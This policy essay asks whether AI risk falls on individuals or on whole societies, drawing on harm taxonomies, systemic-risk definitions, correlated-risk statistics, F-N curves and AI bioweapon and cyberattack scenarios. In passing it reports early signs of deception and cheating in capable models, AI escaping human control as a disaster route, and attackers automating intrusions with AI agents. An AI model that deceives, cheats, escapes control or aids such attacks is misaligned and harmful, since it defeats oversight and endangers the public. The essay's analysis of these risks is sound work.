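# Is AI Risk a Risk to Society as a Whole or to Individuals, and Why the Difference Matters for Regulation

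## The kinds of harm and the argument that AI is different

Governments regulate most dangerous products assuming that each accident will harm a limited number of people. Researchers, company heads and lawmakers disagree about whether that assumption holds for artificial intelligence (AI). Some expect the most capable AI systems to put whole societies at risk, and want companies to show that a system is safe before releasing it. Others think that danger is unproven, and want the law to deal with the harm AI already does to particular people. Whether the assumption holds affects how much a country can rely on lawsuits and insurance after an accident, and how much testing and approval it should require beforehand.

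A car crash injures the people in and around the car. A faulty drug can injure thousands of patients, but most of the population never takes it. In both cases society still functions, so victims can claim compensation in court, investigators can look for the defect, and the manufacturer can withdraw the product. An AI failure that affected everyone could disrupt these remedies. If a system helped somebody spread an engineered virus around the world, judges and inspectors would be among the sick, and the company responsible could hardly pay for the damage even if a court ordered it to.

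The argument built on this contrast runs as follows:

1. Familiar technologies such as cars and drugs harm people separately. One crash or one bad batch injures some people and leaves everyone else unharmed.
2. Because the rest of society survives, it can compensate the victims, learn from the failure and correct the product.
3. Advanced AI could harm all of society at once, or harm it beyond repair.
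4. So rules made for separate harms are not enough for advanced AI.

Critics answer that premise 3 is speculation, which is a poor basis for law. They add that rules aimed at an imagined disaster could draw attention away from the people AI harms now.

The conclusion is fairly modest because someone who accepts it can keep every existing rule and only has to add new ones. The four steps don't establish what those should be. The argument also slightly oversimplifies existing law, since regulators already test drugs before sale rather than waiting for patients to fall ill.

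### Who has made the argument

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, gave the best-known version of the contrast with cars and drugs at a meeting of US state governors on 15 July 2017. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) reports that he told them AI threatens the existence of civilisation in a way that car accidents, air crashes, faulty drugs and bad food never did. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he said those older dangers were "not harmful to society as a whole". He had just described how regulation usually comes about: bad things happen, the public protests, and years later the government sets up an agency. He thought that would be too late for AI. His other reason for wanting a regulator did not depend on the size of the harm. A company that slows down alone loses to its competitors, so only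 an outsider can make all of them pause.

A month later Musk argued almost the reverse. In a tweet reproduced by Fortune (2017), he wrote that governments regulate cars, planes, food and drugs because these endanger the public, and that they should regulate AI too. Here he treats AI as one more dangerous product, so a reader can agree without believing that it threatens civilisation. By September 2023 he had returned to his earlier contrast. Edgerton (2023), citing a person in the room, reported that Musk warned US senators at a closed meeting about risks to civilisation and told them not to worry about self-driving cars, which his own company was developing.

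Premise 3 is much older than Musk's speech. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, traces it to the fiction of Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. Computer scientists took it up after the Second World War. Alan Turing warned about it in 1951, and Norbert Wiener worried in 1960 about how to make sure that the purpose people put into a machine is the one they want. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 that a machine able to improve itself might quickly escape control.

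In May 2023 many of the field's leading figures signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Extinction is the extreme case of existential risk, which also includes a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. They compared AI with "pandemics and nuclear war", which are very different precedents from cars and drugs. The signatories included the heads of several AI companies, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. LeCun publicly disagreed with the statement. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) saw the disagreement among experts as a sign of great uncertainty and, given the stakes, as sufficient reason for more research into the risks.

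Bengio has since become firmer. In an interview with Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), he said that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the past year, when researchers began to find early signs of deception and cheating in the most capable models. The interview marked the release of the *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs. The report surveys the science, and its advisers were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recommend no policy, but they say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in useless rules, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

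In a discussion of Musk's warning on NPR, the US public radio network, the reporter Aarti Shahani raised a more immediate concern. In her hypothetical example, passengers give lower ratings to Black and brown Uber drivers, perhaps because the drivers' accents annoy them. The company's algorithm could then dismiss more of those drivers, and no regulator requires the company to test for this. Shahani wanted tests and certification, the kind of rules that premise 4 points towards, but her reason was ordinary discrimination. The case for stricter rules can therefore hold even if premise 3 fails.

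### Individual, collective and societal harm

Critch and Russell distinguish harm to individual persons from harm to an entire society, which they call "societal-scale". They also count harm to individuals and groups as societal-scale once it is widespread enough.

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021), a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. The paper distinguishes three kinds of harm by whose interest is set back, and illustrates all three with a single biased facial recognition system.

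- Individual harm falls on an identifiable person. The system leads its user, a police force for instance, to discriminate against a particular person of colour.
- Collective harm is the sum of similar individual harms within a group. Here the group is all the people of colour whom the system scans, who may be complete strangers to one another.
- Societal harm is harm to an interest that society holds in common. Everyone, whatever their skin colour and whether or not a camera ever scans them, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

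Smuha holds that societal harm is more than the sum of the harms to individuals. That sum counts only the people whom the system mistreated. People whom the system never affected also have an interest in an equal society, and this interest differs from each victim's interest in not suffering discrimination. Even a court that compensated every victim in full would therefore not account for all of the harm.

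Harm to equality in a society can arguably still be understood as harm to individuals, because individual people have an interest in living in an equal society. Adding up a small harm to every citizen might therefore capture it. In practice, this account and one that treats the harm as belonging to society as a whole have much the same result, because a citizen who suffers so small a harm has little prospect of bringing a case over it.

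Smuha's other examples show more clearly that harm can extend beyond the individuals directly affected. A firm can use profiles built from personal data to manipulate voters. Someone who consents to the use of her data gives up some of her own protection, but her fellow citizens must also live with the election result, and they did not consent. Or a public official may decide on welfare benefits using a system whose reasoning he cannot check. A claimant he wrongly refuses suffers individual harm. If officials in general can no longer explain why their decisions are lawful, the rule of law weakens even for people who never claimed a benefit.

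European law mostly relies on injured individuals to challenge such practices, and Smuha gives three reasons they often will not. They may never learn that an opaque system harmed them, or be unable to prove it. They may know, but find the loss too small to justify the cost of a case. Or they may have agreed to the practice in return for some personal benefit. Pollution once raised similar difficulties, and EU lawmakers responded with environmental rules that do not depend on an injured claimant. Smuha proposes the same for AI: compulsory impact assessments, independent public monitoring, and access to the courts without proof of individual harm. This argument supports premise 4 without relying on a catastrophe.

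In these terms, Musk's examples, car crashes and faulty drugs, cause individual harm and, added up, collective harm. Sources differ on whether he spoke of harm to "certain sets of people" (the e-Discovery Team transcript) or "certain individuals" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk warns AI is a 'fundamental risk'*), but his argument is the same either way.

Bad food, which he put on the same list, fits less well. Critch and Russell point out that a little lead in each meal is imperceptible to the person who eats it, yet over time it damages the mental health of a population, and institutions need mentally healthy people to run them. A familiar product could therefore do society-wide harm, meaning any harm that reaches a society as a whole, whether through one event or a slow process. Food regulation now prevents this harm. Premise 1 is therefore too sweeping. The lead case is a precedent for AI's risk,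 but also for regulating it, since governments responded with testing and record-keeping.

### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

In much of the debate about society-wide harm, people use the term "systemic risk", often to mean different things.

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down and not only a part of it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces this usage to studies of the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of local banks set off failures elsewhere. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz's later definition centres on an event that starts a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. The risk is systemic because the banks are connected, so even a very large loss at one bank creates no systemic risk if it stops there.

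The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal test has further parts, including a significant impact on the EU market. Hacker and colleagues object that this definition places the danger inside one component, whereas finance researchers study how components interact.

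Bengio and colleagues use the term for the effects of widespread deployment. They distinguish these from malicious use, where someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, and from malfunctions, where a system fails. Their two main examples are disruption to the labour market and the weakening of human autonomy. One study they cite found that clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of using AI support, although no one had misused the tool and it had not malfunctioned. If this happened across many professions, a society could lose skills it would need when the tools failed.

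These last two meanings are nearly opposite. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues describe systemic risks as arising from changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities", while European lawmakers made capabilities the core of their definition. If a terrorist used a leading model to help make a biological weapon, this would fall under one of the four systemic risks specified in the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. The other three are loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues would classify the attack as malicious use, and an economist would ask whether it made one institution after another fail. Bengio and colleagues do count the slow loss of clinical skill as systemic, but it is not among the code's four risks.

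The categories can also overlap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They discuss manipulation mainly as malicious use, for instance, but note that a flood of manipulative content could erode public trust in information generally.

### Large harm, systemic harm and threats to civilisation

Hacker and colleagues try to bring some order to this. From definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems they draw four criteria for judging whether a risk from AI or from an online platform is systemic:

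- Scale: the harm affects a large part of a whole system.
- Harm beyond the sum of individual harms: a social or institutional function fails, over and above what each victim suffers. This is close to Smuha's societal harm.
- Irreversibility: the harm may last for a long time or be impossible to undo.
- Complexity: the parts of the system are so connected that a failure can spread from one to another in ways nobody can fully predict.

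False statements by chatbots can harm individuals or society as a whole. ChatGPT once wrongly linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. The harm to him was grave, but Hacker and colleagues do not regard such a case as systemic as long as it stays exceptional. They do regard the harm as systemic if chatbots produce so many plausible falsehoods that people stop trusting their sources of information, including evidence in court. Correcting a false statement does much less to restore this trust than to repair the harm from a single case.

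A weakness of the criteria is that they are easy to meet. Hacker and colleagues set no threshold for any of the four, and all three contested examples they test (large-scale discrimination, false outputs, and damage to the climate and environment) qualify. A regulator with a limited budget would still have to choose among these harms.

Even so, the criteria help to distinguish between harms that are all called "large". Road crashes do enormous collective harm, killing a great many people every year, but this harm is not systemic, because one crash does not set off the next and courts and hospitals keep working. AI-made sexual images are closer to the border between collective and systemic harm. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that somebody had made such images of them without their consent. Each victim has a separate claim,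 but when the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of these images on the social network X, Hacker and colleagues called it a nearly perfect example of systemic risk, because the model and the platform together made the material and spread it.

A risk can also be systemic without endangering civilisation. Critch and Russell describe the "flash crash" of 2010, in which share-trading algorithms from various companies reacted to one another and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. No single company was responsible. The crash meets the criteria of scale and complexity, but it was not irreversible, because people stepped in afterwards and undid the damage. The financial crisis of 2008 was far worse and destabilised whole economies, but governments survived it and changed their rules. In 2010, EU lawmakers added a definition of systemic risk to financial law.

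Both events struck a whole system at once, which is half of premise 3's claim about AI, but society survived to repair the damage and learn from it, as in premise 2. Harm to everyone at once is therefore not enough to establish the argument's conclusion. Its defenders also have to show either that AI could do damage beyond repair, or that the first disaster could do so much harm that no government should be willing to learn by letting it happen.

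## Why one large harm is not the same as many small ones

Two dangers can kill the same number of people on average and still need different rules. Suppose a region has a million people, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from some hazard each year. On average the hazard kills 1,000 people a year, whether they die one at a time, as in car crashes, or many at once. But a government that knows only this average does not know how bad the worst year could be or whether there will be any warning.

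### The same average with a different spread

Suppose the deaths are independent, meaning that one person's death makes nobody else's more or less likely. Good and bad luck then largely cancel out across a million people, and the yearly toll stays close to 1,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the toll typically strays from its average, is about 32, so between 940 and 1,060 people die in roughly 19 years out of 20.

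Now suppose the hazard is a single event that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone in the region, and otherwise kills nobody. Each person's risk is still 1 in 1,000 and the average is still 1,000 deaths a year, but the death toll in any given year is never close to that average. The standard deviation of annual deaths is about 31,600, a thousand times larger than before.

One formula covers both cases and everything between them:

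variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Here n is the number of people (1,000,000), p is each person's probability of dying (0.001), and r is the correlation between any two people's deaths. The correlation is 0 if the deaths are independent and 1 if the two people always live or die together. The formula assumes that p is the same for everyone and r is the same for every pair. The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent deaths. The part inside the brackets accounts for correlation. It multiplies r by n − 1, the number of other people each person can be paired with, so even a tiny correlation is multiplied by almost a million.

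| Correlation r | Standard deviation of yearly deaths |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 32 |
| 0.000001 | about 45 |
| 0.01 | about 3,160 |
| 1 | about 31,600 |

Someone comparing the fates of two neighbours would hardly notice a correlation of 0.01, yet it makes the standard deviation a hundred times larger. Such a correlation can arise from a hazard that strikes at random about one year in eleven, raising everyone's risk of death to 11 in 1,000 and killing about 11,000 people. In the other years nobody dies. Almost 99% of the population survives even a year when the hazard strikes, so a weak correlation can accompany a very bad disaster that is still far from killing everyone in the region.

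If deaths are correlated, a larger population doesn't make the total much more predictable either. When deaths are independent, the standard deviation shrinks from about 3% of the average death toll for a million people to 0.3% for 100 million, which is why insurers like to have many customers. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation stays at roughly three times the average, whatever the population size.

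### Prediction, learning and recovery

Investigators can learn from deaths that occur independently. After ten years they have about 10,000 to study, enough to estimate the yearly rate to within about 2%. If a new safety rule cuts that rate by a tenth, they will soon see the difference.

Observers can learn almost nothing about the all-or-nothing event from experience. There is a 99% chance of ten years without a death, and a 90% chance of a century without one. If the risk were ten times smaller, the chance of a century without deaths would be 99%, so such a century is poor evidence of which risk the region faces. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000, observers would need about 3,000 years without the event. In practice they have to rely on near misses, models of how the event could happen, and expert judgement.

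Recovery also differs. After an ordinary year of independent deaths, 999,000 people remain to look after the bereaved and correct whatever went wrong. Help after the all-or-nothing event has to come from outside the region, which is impossible if the region is the whole world.

### Heavy tails and ruin

In these examples the size of the worst event is known. For many real hazards it isn't, so it matters how quickly larger events become rarer. If they do so only slowly, the hazard has a heavy tail. Suppose that accidents killing ten times as many people are a tenth as frequent. Accidents that kill 10 to 100 people, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000 then all contribute equally to the long-run average death toll. The average keeps growing as larger accidents are included, up to some limit such as the size of the population. If accidents ten times as large were instead a hundredth as frequent,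 each range would add only a tenth as much as the one below it, and ignoring the largest accidents would barely change the average.

When harms have a heavy tail, the historical record can look reassuring simply because the worst accident hasn't happened yet. According to *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), the economist Martin Weitzman went further in 2009 and argued that cost-benefit analysis cannot assess such risks at all. Much of the later debate was about his formula for how people value consumption, so his result is less general than it sounds. The point about historical records doesn't depend on that formula.

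Ruin is a loss from which a society cannot recover. Unlike other very large losses, it leaves no later years over which to average the harm. A large society can lose 1,000 people a year and continue indefinitely, but if it faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin each year, it has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, however well it does in the meantime.

Economists disagree about how much to spend on avoiding ruin. Rheinberger and Treich describe how the judge Richard Posner valued the prevention of human extinction at $336 quadrillion, by assuming 12 billion people at $28 million each. He deliberately set the value of a life high to reflect the horror of extinction, but others still found the total much too small. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, pointed out that the standard method of maximising expected utility (the average of how good the outcomes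 are, weighted by probability) caps the share of its welfare that a society should give up to avoid a catastrophe, and that the cap falls in proportion to the probability. Roughly, a society with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything should give up no more than a thousandth of what it has.

### How safety engineers measure the two kinds of risk

Engineers who assess chemical plants and nuclear power stations distinguish individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person, such as someone living next to the plant, will die in an accident there within a year. Societal risk, as they use the term, concerns how often a single accident might kill many people. The two hazards in the imaginary region have the same individual risk, so a regulator who looked only at that measure would treat them alike.

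Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, sets limits for both. It distinguishes a "tolerable" risk from an acceptable one. In HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), people tolerate a risk if they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect further reductions where possible. The upper limits of what is tolerable for individuals appear in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001):

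- 1 in 1,000 a year for workers
- 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom somebody else imposes the risk

For comparison, lightning kills about one person in 10 million a year. HSE thinks people treat that risk as negligible partly because lightning usually kills only one person at a time.

Engineers plot societal risk on an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the expected number of accidents per year that kill N *or more* people. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, so each step multiplies the figure by ten. If the curve is at 1 in 2,000 where N is 50, the engineers expect an accident with at least 50 deaths about once in 2,000 years. An accident with 300 deaths also counts towards this figure, so the curve never rises from left to right.

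HSE's criterion is a single point on this graph. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, so the plant in the example would fail. The all-or-nothing event would also fail, since its frequency of 1 in 1,000 is five times the limit. A million separate risks of 1 in 1,000 would not appear on the graph at 50 deaths, although they would exceed the individual limit for the public. American AI laws also use the number 50, but to define a catastrophe rather than to limit how often one may happen.

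A regulator extends the criterion to accidents of other sizes by drawing a line through the point. If the line allows accidents with 500 deaths once in 50,000 years, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, and the line has a slope of −1. A steeper line might allow accidents with 500 deaths only once in 500,000 years, which treats one such accident as worse than ten accidents with 50 deaths each.

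In its 2001 document, HSE traces the criterion to a group of industrial installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living around them, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE warns that the figure applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It may be even less suitable for a technology that people use all over the world.

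The limit also applies to each site separately, so one that sounds very strict for a single plant can permit a good deal of risk across an industry. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reported that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites in Britain exceeded the limit. If all 1,400 had been exactly at the limit, Britain could have expected such an accident every three or four years.

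O'Donnell's paper also shows how easily a regulator can overlook societal risk. When someone proposed new housing near a hazardous site, HSE based its advice on individual risk and the new residents, and ignored how many people already lived nearby. Each new estate could pass while the number of people one explosion might kill kept rising.

### Whether a large accident should count for more than its deaths

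Standard cost-benefit analysis gives a government no reason to pay more to prevent one accident that kills 100 people than to prevent 100 accidents that kill one person each. It multiplies the expected number of deaths by a dollar value per life, which Rheinberger and Treich put at about $8 million for the US Environmental Protection Agency at the time. On that basis, removing either hazard from the imaginary region is worth $8 billion a year.

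A regulator who wants to give large accidents extra weight can raise the number of deaths in each accident to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.2, for example, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as about 250 accidents that kill one person each.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has given perhaps the clearest case for giving extra weight to very large harms. He imagines three environmental problems, each with an expected toll of 200 lives. The first will certainly kill 200 people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million, about two-thirds of the US population when he wrote. Sunstein would deal with the third problem first, because he thinks losing 200 million people at once is much worse than a million separate losses of 200. This is plausible because a country that lost two-thirds of its people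 would probably also lose much of its ability to feed and govern the rest.

Most people in surveys don't agree that large accidents deserve priority. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 survey results on choices about other people's lives, and in 13 of them respondents preferred, or at least accepted, the option with the larger possible disaster. In one survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the opposite. According to O'Donnell, HSE's own literature review found little evidence that society is averse to multiple deaths as such. People reacted more strongly to accidents that they dreaded, that seemed to reveal future dangers, or that they could blame on a company or the government.

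Someone who gives extra weight to a single large harm might object that these surveys don't settle the matter, and that objection has some merit.

The answers are hypothetical, most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 people, and small changes of wording can reverse the result. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of respondents chose a programme that would certainly save 200 people out of 600 over a gamble that would save the same number on average. When the same programme was described as 400 certain deaths, 78% chose the gamble. People may also be unable to feel the difference between very large numbers of deaths, in which case their answers reflect a limit of imagination more than a considered view.

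Two examples about air travel in Rheinberger and Treich's paper help explain why intuitions conflict. The US President and Vice President do not fly together, because the country needs one of them to survive. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four who know that one of four aircraft is defective should all board the same one. Each person's risk is the same either way, but flying together almost removes the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others. So deaths that happen together are worse when something valuable depends on someone surviving, and can be less bad when the main additional harm is grief. This suggests that a government should count the loss of a working society as a harm in its own right, rather than crudely approximating it with an exponent on the number of deaths.

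Even a regulator who wants to give large accidents extra weight may not want to do so with a line on an F-N graph. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that such limits can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, gave a simple example in which the limit for one plant is 1/N, so accidents killing 10 or more people may happen 0.1 times a year, and accidents killing 100 or more may happen 0.01 times a year. Plant A, where an accident kills 10 people once every ten years, and Plant B, where an accident kills 100 people once every hundred years, are both exactly at the limit.

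Together, the two plants are well below the limit for two plants, 2/N, when they should be exactly at it. Accidents that kill 10 or more people happen 0.11 times a year, against a permitted 0.2, and accidents that kill 100 happen 0.01 times, against a permitted 0.02. The pair therefore uses only 55% of its allowance, although neither plant has become safer. This happens because the test depends only on where a curve comes closest to the limit, and the two plants reach their limits at different numbers of deaths.

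Evans and Verlander would instead add up the harm from accidents of every size, weighted by probability, and choose the option with the lowest total. Their objection is mathematically sound, but it applies only to the limit line. The curve still shows what sort of accidents to expect. A regulator can also still give large accidents extra weight by including it in the measure of harm. HSE concedes that the curve has drawbacks but keeps it as a helpful tool "in the absence of much else".

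Giving extra weight to catastrophes can also conflict with fairness. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) shows that an aversion to catastrophes is incompatible with a preference for spreading risk equally. Rheinberger and Treich describe an experiment by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin that illustrates the conflict. A health officer has a limited amount of serum for 100 islanders. Equal doses leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners leaves them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with a 15% risk. The expected number of deaths is ten either way, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

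But for one northerner and one southerner, the chance that both die is 1% with equal doses (10% × 10%) and 0.75% with unequal doses (5% × 15%). Sharing the risk fairly makes it slightly more likely that people die together, so someone who cares enough about avoiding large death tolls would have to give the southerners no doses.

People don't always choose fairness. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked whether it was better to sacrifice one unidentified person out of 100 or to expose all 100 to independent risks of 1 in 100. Of 118 respondents, 100 approved of the sacrifice, which limits the deaths to one, whereas independent risks could kill more. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 respondents preferred to share the risk.

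Keeney's result has an important limitation when applied to AI because it assumes independent risks, whereas real catastrophes usually have a shared cause, as Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. They found conditions under which the conflict persists, but the islander example shows that it may be small. Equal doses raise the variance of the death toll from 8.75 to 9, but the variance would be 900 if the islanders all lived or died together. A government can therefore do far more about catastrophes by removing shared causes than by distributing risk unfairly.

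### Numerical limits for AI

An equivalent limit for AI might be that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack with 1,000 deaths by more than one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this kind of limit a risk threshold and examines its use in other industries. US aviation rules, for instance, allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI companies did not appear to have anything similar in 2024. Some had capability thresholds instead. Under these, if a model reaches a specified ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards before going ahead.

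The main reason was practical. A company can test what its model can do, but to estimate the risk it would also need to know how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society could defend itself. Governments hold much of that information. There were also few past incidents to learn from, which is the same difficulty as with the all-or-nothing event. Koessler and colleagues also worried that a company with a numerical limit to meet would have an incentive to produce low estimates.

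They therefore recommended using the two kinds of threshold together. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model could contribute to harm, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk above the limit. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on the capabilities. They noted that without the earlier steps, companies tended to ask whether a capability could cause a disaster but not how likely that was, which could make their thresholds stricter than necessary.

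Other industries give little guidance on how low the limit for AI should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators consider acceptable ranges from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for certain installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI limit would also need to specify where and over what period harm counts. American nuclear regulators consider the population within 50 miles of a power station, but an AI model can contribute to harm anywhere. And if a terrorist group took several years to develop a weapon with a model's help, a limit on harm within 12 months of the model's release would not cover the harm from that weapon.

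Two years later, capability thresholds were still the usual practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes some progress on measuring risk directly. Researchers have built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps, estimates how much AI helps with each step, and combines the results. Cyberattacks suit this approach relatively well because they happen often enough to provide data, whereas there is no relevant history for the loss of human control over AI.

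Ziosi and colleagues find several weaknesses in thresholds based on capabilities. When models cross the same threshold, one company may stop a release while another adds safeguards, and companies often leave no safety margin for errors in their tests. Capability tests also reveal little about harm to fundamental rights. In aviation, a public regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI developers largely set their own thresholds.

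There is also no agreed method for adding the risks together. A developer might judge the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation to be acceptable one by one without asking whether their total is acceptable. Many companies measure only the risk that a new model adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. Each release can then appear to add little risk while the total risk from all the models in use keeps rising.

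## How a single AI event could harm a whole society

The debate is mostly about three ways AI could cause a disaster: somebody uses it to help make a biological weapon, attackers use it to disable computer systems that a whole country depends on, or an AI system escapes the control of the people running it. Researchers can run laboratory tests of some of the steps that lead from an AI model's abilities to a disaster, and a few of these steps have now happened in real life, but nobody has seen a whole sequence happen.

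### Biological weapons

Someone with little training who wanted to attack people with a pathogen could use a language model to gather scattered scientific information, explain it and suggest why an experiment failed. They would still have to obtain equipment and restricted materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen. The attack would harm a whole society only if the disease spread from person to person faster than health services could contain it. Unlike a bomb or a poison, an epidemic can keep growing without further effort from the attacker.

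Several safeguards make it harder to use AI to cause a pandemic. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and makers of synthetic DNA can screen orders. If a disease did get out, early detection, cleaner indoor air and drugs that work against many viruses could limit its spread.

The best evidence concerns the quality of the advice. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Such troubleshooting draws partly on practical knowledge that people normally gain only by working in a laboratory, so the result weakens the argument that a novice can learn nothing more from a model than from a search engine.

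It is less clear whether a novice could act on the advice. Researchers study this by giving some participants an AI model and others only the internet. Early studies found little or no difference between the groups, but they had few participants, and the models they tested soon went out of date. In a later study, models without safeguards helped participants substantially, but only substitute tasks were tested because a realistic test could break the law or spread dangerous knowledge. In 2025, several leading developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests had neither proved nor ruled out that the models could help a novice make a weapon.

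Chatbot refusals also don't cover the specialised AI tools that biologists use to design proteins and other molecules. One survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Researchers have already used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch. The virus infects bacteria rather than people, so the experiment does not show that anyone could design a virus that would cause a human epidemic.

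People try to misuse general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven areas in which the company disrupted malicious activity between December 2025 and August 2026. But an attempt is weak evidence of how far the person would have got.

The laboratory work is the step most likely to stop an attack. AI advice can't supply restricted materials, and experts disagree about whom it helps most. If it mainly helps novices, many more people could attempt an attack, but most would probably fail in the laboratory. If it mainly helps trained biologists, far fewer people could use it, but they could already do much of the practical work.

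### Cyberattacks on shared infrastructure

AI can help attackers find weaknesses in software, write code to exploit them and repeat the attack against many targets. To harm a whole society, attackers would also have to hit something that many organisations share, get in before anyone repairs the weakness, and interrupt services such as power or water for longer than people can manage without them. Software updates, separate networks, backups and manual controls can each prevent an attack from causing this much harm.

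A weakness shared by most websites came to light on 21 October 2026. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) reported that nearly 70% of websites needed an emergency update to PHP, the programming language they run on. Two flaws could let an attacker take full control of a web server. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026), PHP's security team had known about the problem since at least 2024, but work on a fix stalled because nobody could see a practical way to exploit it. AI tools then helped researchers find a practical way to do so.

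The flaws put most of the web at risk at once, and a shared cause like this makes losses correlated. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and later millions. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution. Accounts differ on whether any attack succeeded. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attacks by 24 October, while Amazon's security researchers described the flaw as broadly exploited.

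Defenders had a head start because researchers at the security firm Calif had built working attacks in early August, more than two months before the announcement. That left time to prepare a repair, and Cloudflare switched on its protections about nine hours early. If criminals had worked out the attack first, website owners would have had no update to install. AI turned an old flaw into a usable attack, and it also helped test the repair.

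Meanwhile, attackers were using AI for more of their work. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. The nearest case was an intrusion, disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people made the critical decisions. By autumn, criminals and suspected state hackers were using Artex, a free program that connects to a language model and automates much of an intrusion.

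An FBI alert of 13 November gives some of the few available figures. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some intruders gained privileged access to a network in under three hours. Attackers using Artex took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, a compromise involving a cloud backup service gave attackers a route to more than 2,250 downstream customers. The security company CrowdStrike reported that one Chinese group breached about 140 targets in 11 days.

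Other agencies described the same trend with fewer numbers. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks using autonomous tools had risen noticeably since September. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that these attacks led to break-ins and disrupted organisations' work, but that the attackers were finding old kinds of weakness faster, not exploiting new ones. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) says that the attackers often paired the tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

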